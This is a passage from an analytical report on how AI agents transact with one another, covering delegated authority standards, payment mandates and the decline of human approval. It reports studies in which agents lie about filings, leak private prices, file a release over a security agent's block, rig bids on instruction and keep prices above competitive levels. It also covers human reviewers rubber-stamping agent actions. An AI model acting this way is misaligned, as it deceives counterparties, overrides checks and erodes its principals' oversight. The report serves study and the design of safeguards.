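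Over 180 negotiation runs, teams of four agents scored lower than pairs, and the researchers often found false claims about filings and leaked reservation prices.

An objection from another agent had little effect unless the procedure enforced it. In one software release, a security agent asked to see a file that might contain a malicious component. The release agent, which had private instructions to get the release out, withheld the file. The security agent formally blocked the release, but the release agent filed an approval anyway, and the run scored 0.88.

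Other misconduct depended on the model. In a simulated car market, the researchers told some buyers' agents to coordinate against the dealer. Agents running GPT and Grok complied, and one held back its offer so that the dealer would see only one bid. Claude agents refused, and one called the plan bid rigging. No model colluded without instructions. This is mildly reassuring about the price-fixing concerns that companies have raised with the French competition authority, but agents that meet repeatedly in a real market might learn to coordinate on their own.

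Most of these failures did not show up in the overall score because it mainly measured the lead agent's final document. Replacing the lead changed the score considerably, while replacing the specialists made little consistent difference. Longer documents also tended to score higher. One run scored 0.91 even though the lead wrote a zoning report without consulting the only other agent, which had the text of the zoning rules. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend judging each agent separately by what its own principal asked for.

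A better messaging system would not have prevented this. When the researchers replaced A2A with a simple relay, the results did not change systematically.

The study shows what can go wrong, but the researchers explicitly make no claim about how often, and the 42% describes only their own negotiations. Some scenarios included instructions to deceive or collude, which probably made failures more common than in routine work. Automated tools did much of the labelling, and people confirmed the consequential cases but could not read everything. Salesforce has published the logs, so others can check the labels. Each model mostly ran in its maker's own software, with Claude always in Claude Code, so the researchers can't fully separate a model's behaviour from the effects of that software.

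### Honest agents and a meeting room

Several agents working together can fail at even a very small job. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington had agents built on OpenClaw arrange 30-minute meetings between a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants. Each agent could see only its own principal's calendar. A single agent with all the calendars could have solved any of these scheduling problems. In half the setups, every agent used GPT-5.4. In the others, one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers ran each setup ten times.

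With honest agents, success generally fell as the number of people rose. Even with one student, the GPT agents exchanged more than a hundred messages per run, because they kept thanking each other and acknowledging the thanks after booking the meeting. When several students wanted separate meetings, the professor's agent usually gave slots to whoever asked first, and it turned away later students it could have fitted in by moving an earlier meeting.

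Group meetings failed for a different reason. By default, the professor's agent kept its conversation with each assistant separate, so when it replied to one it didn't know what another had just told it. Some assistants received different times for the same meeting. With Opus as the professor's agent, every attempt with more than one assistant failed. When the researchers gave each agent a single memory for all its conversations, the success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%.

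In the one-to-one meetings, shared memory led the Opus agent to start sending students updates about meetings they had no part in. The same trade-off applies to a supplier's agent. If Harlow's agent keeps one memory for all its customers, it can plan deliveries better, but it could also mention one customer's order to another.

Putting everyone in one group conversation reduced the number of messages by a factor of 3 to 10 with Opus and 20 to 25 with GPT, but it did not reliably produce more successful meetings. Several agents would write replies at the same time, each answering a message that was already out of date.

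The researchers then replaced one honest agent with a faulty one. In some runs, the faulty agent answered promptly but always had an excuse for why its principal couldn't attend. When the professor's agent ran on GPT, it often booked the meeting and then cancelled it after the objection. When it ran on Opus, it often booked nothing and waited for the professor to decide, so the approval step held up the work. Nobody had told the agents how many people were enough for a meeting or who could postpone it.

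In other runs, the faulty agent falsely told its victim that another appointment had been cancelled. The victim sometimes deleted the appointment, even after noting that it hadn't verified the claim. GPT agents were deceived this way more often than Opus was, but the researchers had refined their attacks on GPT. The models refused direct requests to lie but passed on false information that their principal presented as fact, so an agent can spread its principal's lies without knowing they are false.

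Private information was the easiest thing to get. Several students' agents each asked for the professor's availability on a different weekday, and an adversary combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's week. Each request looked harmless, and in every run the professor's agent disclosed when the professor was free and named events on the calendar. Suppliers' agents could pool a buyer's answers in a similar way.

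With only ten runs per setup, small differences could be due to chance, but a rise from 0% to 90% is very unlikely to be. The models were also older than those in the Salesforce study, and the agents had no guidance on how to communicate. Chugh and colleagues acknowledge that simple guidelines might stop the agents from endlessly thanking each other.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that capable agents fail even without an attacker, disclose private information without good reason and act on claims they haven't verified. The studies differ slightly on verification. Some agents in the scheduling experiments demanded proof before giving up an appointment, but they asked the sender for it, while the Salesforce researchers looked for agents that went to the source themselves. Larger groups did worse in both studies, with more early filings in one and fewer successful meetings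 in the other.

The researchers expect better models to help but not to solve the problem, and they want shared rules and software to perform the checks that agents skip. Chugh and colleagues have proposed a "social harness", a layer of software that governs an agent's dealings with other agents, but have not tested the design as a whole. The Salesforce runs offer some direct support. In sealed-bid auctions, for example, a rule requiring the highest authorised bid to win stopped deceptive agents from changing the result.

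The Salesforce agents often contacted nobody, while the scheduling agents kept sending messages. These findings probably differ because a request to arrange a meeting already names the people to contact, which fits the Salesforce finding about wording. An order for servers names Harlow but may not mention the staff who run the loading bay, so the buyer's agent could exchange many messages with Harlow's agent without learning that the bay closes on Fridays.

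## How an agent proves whom it acts for and what it may do

When the order for forty servers arrives, Harlow's system can identify the account it came from. But the account doesn't show whether the buyer's company allowed its agent to spend $190,000, or whether that permission still holds. Authentication establishes which agent is calling, while authorisation establishes what the agent may do and for whom.

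### Naming both the agent and its principal

A genuine login may not lead back to anyone responsible. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this happens inside a company. The agent may use an account that several people share, it may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing, or nobody may have linked its identity to an accountable owner. They think mature technology can solve these problems because one company runs the whole identity system. But Harlow can't fix the buyer's identity system, so it depends on what the buyer's company puts into the agent's credential.

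*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposes that the credential identify both the agent and its principal. Harlow could then, for example, set a lower order limit for this agent than for the company's own staff, or block a faulty agent without closing the company's account. The agent would also have to prove that it holds a private key matching the credential, so a thief who copied only the credential couldn't use it.

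### What OAuth expects of a person

Many web services handle authorisation with OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another service without receiving the password. Suppose a purchasing manager connects the agent to Harlow's ordering system in March.

1. The agent's software sends the manager to Harlow's login page.
2. Harlow shows a consent screen that lists what the software wants to do, such as view prices and place orders.
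3. The manager agrees, and Harlow issues an access token, a string of characters that represents this permission.
4. The software sends the token with each request, and Harlow checks the token without contacting the manager again.

Access tokens often expire within hours, but the software can usually renew them without showing the consent screen again. In September the manager tells the agent to collect quotes but buy nothing. If the agent places an order anyway, Harlow accepts the order because the token is valid and permits orders.

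*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes the same failure. A shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop records the order, the payment service records the charge, and the agent's provider records the instruction. All three records can be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction, which never left the provider's system.

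According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, OAuth assumes that a person consents at the time and that the permission passes only once, from one program to one service. This is slightly too broad, because OAuth also lets a program log in as itself with no user involved. But a token issued that way shows only which program is calling, not what anyone told it to do. Narrower tokens are a more practical remedy. If the manager's company had given the agent a token for quotes only, Harlow would have refused the September order.

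With unmodified OAuth, an agent that takes on a task either reuses its user's own token, so the receiving service can't tell the agent from the user, or relies on a permanent key with broad access. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, has "on-behalf-of" methods that let the service tell them apart. The agent exchanges the user's token for a new one, which shows that the agent is acting for the user but not whether the user still wants the purchase.

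### Passing authority down a chain

In the server purchase, authority passes from a person to an agent, then to the counterparty's agent and finally to a subcontractor's.

| From | To | Authority passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Buyer's agent | Buy forty servers from an approved supplier within two weeks, for at most $200,000 |
| Buyer's agent | Harlow's agent | Charge $190,000 for this order and arrange delivery to the data centre |
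| Harlow's agent | Carrier's agent | Book one delivery slot for this order |

Each agent in the chain may pass on less authority than it received, but never more. The carrier's agent can book a slot but can't charge the buyer, because Harlow's agent didn't pass that right on. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the OpenID login standard, requires this and also requires the system to validate the whole chain. If the buyer's delivery system checked only the last link, it could accept a permission for ten slots that Harlow had validly signed, even though Harlow had received permission for only one. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets companies cap the number of links.

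Narrowing each link isn't enough to protect a spending limit. Suppose the buyer's agent splits the order between two helper agents and gives each of them a limit of $150,000. Both limits are below $200,000, so each link passes the check, yet together the helpers can spend $300,000. The limits also have to add up to no more than the original:

*L*₁ + *L*₂ ≤ $200,000

A single agent can also spend the same limit twice. Suppose it accepts Harlow's offer of $190,000, loses its connection before the confirmation arrives, and accepts another supplier's offer of $185,000. Each supplier sees a valid limit of $200,000, and the company has now committed $375,000. To prevent this, one system has to keep a running total and approve a new order of *x* dollars only if

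spent + reserved + *x* ≤ $200,000

The system must reserve the first $190,000 as soon as it approves the order. If it waits until the payment clears, perhaps on delivery three weeks later, the second order will also pass the check.

An agent can also fail to pass on a limit, as a coordinating agent did with the discount limits in the Salesforce study. If the buyer's agent told a helper only to "buy forty servers", and the helper used an account with $500,000 of credit, the helper could spend more than the $200,000 limit, though nobody had raised it. The limit is safer inside the credential, where software can enforce it, than in a message that an agent has to repeat correctly.

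Companies have no standard format for recording such a chain. *AI Identity* reports that a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry guidelines both treat this gap as blocking adoption by large companies. Even if each company recorded its own link perfectly, the carrier's software might not be able to read the buyer's record.

A2A can carry a request for permission up the chain, for example when the carrier's agent needs a delivery slot. Ghumare points out that pausing a task in the "authentication required" state doesn't grant any permission. The credential should reach the carrier's agent through a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could read it in the task messages. An agent also must not assume that a credential it received during one pause covers later messages in the same task.

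### What Eon found in production

The cloud data company Eon ran into a more basic omission in A2A, which has no standard place to say who is asking. Its engineer Rachel Neriya Schifter explains the problem in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a company's data by passing them to specialist agents. About twenty of these run inside one service, but Eon had to connect others through A2A, including one that interprets the data.

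The right answer can depend on who is asking. Two teams may define "active customer" differently, and some staff may be allowed to see data that others can't. If the question arrives without the person's identity, the remote agent answers as a general service account.

Eon solved this by writing the user's identity into the context ID, a field that A2A provides for grouping related messages. The remote agent extracts the identity and reads the data catalogue with that user's own token, so the answer contains only what the user's role permits. Schifter notes that this works because Eon owns both the client and the remote agent, and that version 1.0 of A2A warns clients not to send their own context IDs unless they understand how the server will process them.

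The same trick wouldn't work with Harlow, which has no reason to look for a manager's name in a conversation number or to trust one it found there. Eon would like A2A to add a dedicated field for the name of the person making the request. Harlow would then know where to find the name, but it would still need something signed by the buyer's company to confirm it.

### The confused deputy

An agent with valid authority can also use it for the wrong party. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The name comes from a case that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

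Suppose Harlow's agent is trying to find out what the buyer pays a rival supplier. It can't open the buyer's purchasing records, but the buyer's agent can, so it asks that agent for last year's server invoices "to match the configuration". The buyer's agent sends them. The buyer's system finds nothing wrong if it checks only whether its own agent may read the invoices. It should also check whether Harlow may see them.

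Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to this mistake because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction. A filter for prompt injection could let the request through, because the request may contain no hidden text or planted command.

They recommend passing on only the permissions a task needs and checking authority again at every privileged action. A request from another agent never counts as proof of permission. In the invoice example, the buyer's company could give its agent access only to the current order, or have software check the recipient before any document leaves the company. Limiting access is simpler, but an agent that can't see old invoices can't use them to judge Harlow's price.

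### A limit that changed during the negotiation

Authority can also change while an agent is using it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company allows its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person responsible notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal at a price above $10,000.

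Suppose the price was $14,000. Whether a check would have stopped the deal depends on when it took place.

| Moment of the check | Limit on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the negotiation | $20,000 | The agent may proceed |
| Just before the agent accepts | $10,000 | The system blocks the acceptance, so there is no deal |
| Just before payment | $10,000 | The system blocks the payment, but the company has already committed itself |

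The decisive check on the buyer's agent's authority comes after the agents settle the price and immediately before the buyer's agent sends its acceptance. Ordinary software should run this check and block the acceptance if the check fails, because a language model might skip it. If the buyer's agent makes a binding offer instead, the check has to come before the offer, since the seller can complete the deal by accepting.

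Reid and colleagues also want agents that are already at work to be interrupted when their permission is reduced or withdrawn. For this example, they suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before the final commitment, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period in which the principal can still withdraw.

The problem gets harder if the agent proves its authority with a signed document. If the company lowers the limit in its database, the document still shows a $20,000 limit, and a supplier that checks only the signature will accept it. The supplier could ask whether the company has revoked the document, or the company could make it expire quickly. King and colleagues propose both, with documents that last hours or days.

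But a document that expires after an hour can't cover a negotiation that takes several days. The company could instead let its agent negotiate without a spending mandate and issue one only when the terms are final. The latest limit would then apply, but a person or a rule in the company's software, rather than the agent, would have to approve the mandate.

### Payment mandates for an absent buyer

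Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most detailed public design for signed spending authority. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. Version 0.2 added purchases made with no person present, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. That version is a pre-release, and AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies.

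When the buyer is present, they see the final basket and approve it. When the buyer is absent, they approve a set of limits beforehand, called an open mandate. The agent later completes a closed mandate for one particular purchase. A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* authorises one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop, for at most $200, within one hour. The purchase works as follows:

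1. The agent drafts the limits. A separate program without a language model shows them to the buyer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
2. That program signs two open mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and the shop, and the payment mandate covers the money. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The buyer leaves. The agent finds the trainers for $199, and the shop signs a checkout with the final details.
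4. The agent signs closed mandates tied to that checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the buyer's limits and releases a payment token.
6. The shop compares the goods with the buyer's limits, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker and use ordinary code for all the checks. A manipulated agent could still pick a poor product, but in this example any attempt to pay $250 or buy from an unknown shop would fail a check. If the shop can't evaluate one of the limits, it must return an error, which can bring the buyer back to approve the purchase personally. The shop can also ask for the buyer when the request is too vague to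 fulfil with confidence.

This protection is weaker against double spending. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of its previous attempt. Software on the agent's side has to enforce this rule. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the buyer had approved two shops for the trainers, a compromised agent might buy a pair from each, spending $398 under a $200 limit.

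For repeated purchases, AP2 allows a total budget. If an agent has spent $700 of a $1,000 budget, a payment of $400 must fail. Whoever checks the budget has to know about every earlier payment, because a company that sees only the $400 would approve it. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the figure as 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. Software that confused the two units could make a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

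AP2 is better suited to buying a pair of trainers than to a negotiated server order. The buyer lists acceptable products by their IDs, so a mandate for "forty servers suitable for our database" would need a new type of limit. One open checkout mandate can't cover several checkouts, so the agent couldn't use it to buy twenty servers from Harlow and twenty from another supplier. The current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so companies have to design longer delegation chains themselves.

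The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the buyer approved and what the shop offered. Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep this evidence or who bears a loss.

### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard and Google developed a related standard, Verifiable Intent. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes it as a signed record that links a customer's identity and instruction to the agent's action. The customer, the shop and the card issuer can each consult the record, but see only the details they need. When the customer is absent, the shop can use it to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

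Mastercard has published the specification and said it would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. Payment companies including Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay have expressed support. Mastercard also intends Verifiable Intent for business procurement, which resembles the server purchase more than consumer shopping does.

Visa announced its own scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. An agent signs its requests to a shop, so the shop can tell an approved shopping agent from other automated traffic. This mainly helps with authentication, and the shop still needs to know whether the customer authorised this purchase.

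The networks are trying to keep their schemes from dividing the market. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports on a joint effort with the payments company Ant International. EMVCo, the technical body that manages chip card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. The framework would let the participants in a card payment see what the customer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information now.

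PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises shops not to wait for one. That is probably good advice for a shop that can pay a provider to support several protocols, but a small supplier such as Harlow might do better to wait until its payment processor offers one. Following a network's rules doesn't settle whether an agent exceeded its authority, and Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that customers can still bring claims against the platform on that ground.

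### Identity standards in progress

Payment schemes cover only purchases, but agents also need to prove their authority when they open a file, change a delivery or sign for a service. Most proposals build on existing login standards. South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) starts from the ID token in OpenID Connect, a signed statement about who a user is, and extends the idea to agents and the authority their users delegate to them.

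South and colleagues also suggest adapting User-Managed Access, an OAuth extension, so that a person with several agents could set the rules in one place and have them reach every agent automatically. This could have helped the company that cut its limit to $10,000, if the new rule had reached its agent before the agent accepted the offer.

King and colleagues submitted their framework to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The framework would place a gateway between the two companies. The buyer's agent gives the gateway its token and states what it intends to do. The gateway exchanges the token for one that works only in Harlow's system and carries the minimum permissions. Another token describes the task, and both the gateway and Harlow check whether anyone has revoked the credentials.

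The exchange step uses an existing IETF standard, but the framework as a whole is an individual draft without official standing. Its March 2026 version expired on 16 September. King and colleagues still list translating identity and delegation between agent protocols as a main difficulty.

The FIDO Alliance has set up two groups, as Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports. One, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how people delegate actions to agents and how a service distinguishes a person's actions from an agent's. The other, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing payment specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Because Google, OpenAI, Mastercard and Visa are involved, this work has a good chance of reaching products, though mostly for consumers at first.

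NIST published a draft concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, and Luitel wrote in August that NIST was still reviewing comments on it. In the paper, NIST asks how an agent can prove its authority and connect it to a person. But NIST proposes to begin with agents inside organisations, where companies have more control, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence that connects the records of all the companies involved.

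Even a finished standard would cover only the agents whose operators adopt it. Reid and colleagues note that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but an agent run on someone's own computer has no such issuer. For an order of $190,000, Harlow would do better to rely on a contract in which the buyer's company names its agent's key and sets an order limit. Harlow's software could then enforce that limit, and the two companies could agree on how the buyer must announce a change.

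## Why human approval and supervision fall away

A spending limit can stop an agent from placing too large an order, but not from placing a bad order within the limit. A company can have a person judge those orders at an approval point. As agents take on more work, companies tend to remove these approval points or keep them after they have stopped making a difference. The number of deals, the speed of the market and reviewers' habits all contribute to this. Even an attentive reviewer can see only their own company's agents, and the company can't undo a deal on its own.

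### More deals than people can read

Suppose a large company runs 200 purchasing agents, and each makes six commitments, for a total of 1,200 an hour. If a reviewer needs three minutes to compare the terms of each commitment with the agent's instructions, checking one hour's commitments takes 60 hours of work. The company would need 60 people reviewing without a break to keep up.

Most companies wouldn't pay for that, so they turn to escalation, in which software sends selected cases to a person and lets the rest proceed. If the software selects 2%, the reviewers get 24 cases an hour. These take a total of 72 minutes to review, which two people can manage.

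The risk is that the software will miss bad deals. If 1% of the deals are bad, the agents make 12 bad deals an hour. If the software sends 90% of those to the reviewers, the other 1.2 an hour go through without anyone seeing them, which adds up to almost ten over an eight-hour day.

| Each hour | Review everything | Review 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for reviewers | 1,200 | 24 |
| Reviewers needed | 60 | 2 |
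| Bad deals among those cases | 12 (1 in 100) | 10.8 (almost 1 in 2) |
| Bad deals that nobody sees | 0 | 1.2 |

The zero in the last row is less reassuring than it looks. Each of the 60 reviewers would read 20 deals an hour and come across a bad one about every five hours, so catching every bad deal would take unusual concentration. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the chance is down to 60% by the 45th review.

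Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. Reviewing everything was less safe because harmless actions used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so it shows how too much review could reduce safety but not how often it does.

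The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on what a bad deal is. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three roles. It rated 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Purchasing managers may disagree just as much about whether a lower price is worth a late delivery. If they do, nobody can say exactly what share of bad deals a filter catches.

Companies that expect to use AI agents have begun to accept limits on human oversight. Sam Hemphill, an executive at Australia's Commonwealth Bank, says in CommBank's *Unlocking the agent-to-agent AI opportunity* (2026) that in some dealings between agents "human oversight of individual decisions is impossible".

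### Offers that expire

A company with plenty of reviewers can still lose deals while waiting for their approval. Suppose Harlow has forty servers left and offers them at $4,750 each to two buyers, first come, first served, for ten minutes. One buyer's agent accepts at once. The other buyer's agent asks a purchasing manager, who is in a meeting and replies after forty minutes. A2A can keep the task open while the manager decides, but keeping it open doesn't reserve the servers.

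After losing a few deals this way, the second company will probably let its agent accept offers without human approval. Its competitors then have the same reason to do so. They might all prefer offers to stay open for a day, but none of them can make that happen by waiting. Sellers may also shorten deadlines on purpose, because a buyer with ten minutes has less time to find a better price.

Sellers' agents are under similar pressure. In Microsoft's simulated market, buyers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a seller's agent that had to wait for a manager to approve each quote would often have sent it too late.

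Reid and colleagues warn that when both sides are fully automated, a deal can close before a principal has time to step in, unless someone has built in a stop. They base this on the speed of the systems and don't measure how many deals companies lose by waiting for approval. The pressure to skip approval must vary a lot between markets. Nobody could approve bids in an advertising auction that clears in milliseconds, but a supplier that needs three weeks to deliver can usually wait a day for an answer.

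Evidence from software development suggests how much waiting for human approval slows work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Some of that difference may be because the busiest developers switched first.

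Speed also makes mistakes larger. In CommBank's example, an agent books 100 flights in two minutes. At that rate, a manager who checked every ten minutes could find 500 bookings.

### Approval as a habit

The best data on how people approve agents' actions also come from coding, where an agent may ask permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

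Users who still get these requests nearly always approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and by August 2026 Anthropic put it at 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which shows that they do object when asked about a whole piece of work.

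To test how closely people check approval requests, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. In each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they were probably less careful than an owner would be. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due entirely to these factors. The decline over a session fits the pattern Turan assumed, but Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while these testers missed five in six dangerous commands even when fresh.

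If the two reviewers for the 200 purchasing agents caught only 13.6% of the bad deals that the filter sent them, 10.5 bad deals an hour would go through instead of 1.2. They would probably do better, because almost half their cases would be bad and they would have three minutes for each one. Still, a company that saw such figures might let the filter reject deals by itself and do without the reviewers.

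Poorly designed requests make the habit worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, an agent might ask to run a setup script without showing its contents. Similarly, a purchasing manager couldn't judge a request to "accept Harlow's revised offer" if it left out the price and the delivery date.

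Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Their repeated approvals may therefore reflect tiredness more than trust, which is a problem for some proposed permission systems that would learn from past approvals what to allow in future. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see a similar danger in training. If developers count approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents that are good at getting approval from tired people.

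Mitchell and colleagues connect these findings to older research on automation. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. A purchasing manager who hasn't negotiated for two years may no longer know whether $4,750 is a good price for a server.

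Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation, from essay writing and from developers' own accounts. It makes it likely that purchasing managers will lose skill, but it can't show how fast. Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents the way they learned to judge search results, because a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise one step of a plan that is already under way.

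### What one company's logs can't show

A reviewer with unlimited time and attention would still see only one company's agents. Suppose Harlow and two competitors sell the same server for $4,700, and each has an agent that sets its price. Harlow's agent tries $4,750. The other two agents notice and match it, and Harlow loses no customers. After ten such steps, all three charge $5,200.

Harlow's log shows ten small price rises, each of which the competitors matched and none of which hurt sales. The other two logs each show an agent following market prices. All three logs would look the same if memory chips had become more expensive. To tell the difference, someone would need the prices and costs of all three companies, but each company has only its own costs. None of them has much reason to ask for the others' costs, because all three are earning more money. Reid and colleagues note that the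 buyers bear the cost.

Something like this has happened with simpler software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations that had a single local rival. Margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36% and point out that the programs could not communicate. An owner who looked only at their own station's software would have missed the cause, because the rise depended on the rival having it too.

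In experiments, agents built on language models have also set prices above the competitive level, at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that gave weight to future profits settled on prices about 22% above that level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
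| 5 | 3% |

The effect nearly disappeared with five sellers, and it broke down when an agent built on a language model faced an older kind of pricing program. Parallel pricing is therefore most likely in markets with a few sellers that use similar agents.

In the Salesforce study of agent teams, by contrast, no model colluded unless the researchers had told it to. The two findings are compatible, because a seller can only learn that price cuts are unprofitable by setting prices repeatedly and watching its rivals react, and a single negotiation offers little chance to do that.

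Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices over 300 rounds. Some kept prices above the competitive level while accurately describing how they set them. For example, an agent can accurately record that it matched a competitor's price because a price war would hurt profits. That record describes no agreement with anyone, and a human manager might write the same thing.

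Buyers' agents can also create such patterns. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at the same moment. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all leave for the next cheapest. Demand swings from one insurer to another, even though each switch appears in the customer's log as a sensible saving.

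### Deals that one side can't undo

A company can let its agents trade freely and correct bad deals later only if the deals are easy to reverse. Correcting mistakes afterwards works reasonably well inside a company, where an engineer can restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. But about half of all the actions were in software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, who is outside the company. The share is probably much higher for agents that deal mainly with other organisations.

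A deal also gets harder to undo as the counterparty acts on it. If the buyer's agent accepts Harlow's offer by mistake, the next three weeks might look like this:

| Time after acceptance | What Harlow has done | What it takes to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | Reserved forty servers | Harlow's consent, which costs it almost nothing |
| Two hours | Turned away another buyer | Harlow's consent, though it may have lost a sale |
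| Two days | Configured the servers and booked a carrier | Payment for the work and the carrier |
| Three weeks | Delivered the servers | A return, a refund and perhaps a dispute |

Requiring human approval would help most just before the acceptance, because the buyer needs Harlow's cooperation at every stage. A queue of 1,200 cases or a ten-minute deadline also makes the requirement hardest to keep at that point.

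Disclosing confidential information is worse than placing an unwanted order, because no payment can reverse the disclosure. Reid and colleagues point out that once data reaches another organisation, the sender has no control over what the recipient's agent does with it. For example, once the buyer's agent has told Harlow its $5,000 limit, it can't take that information back.

### Whether oversight is lost or has moved

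Many people in the industry accept that human approval of each action is disappearing but deny that oversight is disappearing too. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer of the security company HackerOne, says in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* that agents will be too fast for a person to govern each action, so people should supervise the safeguards instead. In Hemphill's terms, companies would move from a "human in the loop", who approves each deal, to "humans at the helm", who watch over the process, or to spot checks of completed work.

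Anthropic has some evidence for such a shift among users of Claude Code. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets the figures the same way. Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action.

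The reasons for the interruptions weaken this conclusion. In Anthropic's breakdown, the most common reason (32%) was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is ordinary collaboration between a developer and a tool. It requires someone to be at the screen, so it doesn't happen when a purchasing agent accepts an offer overnight.

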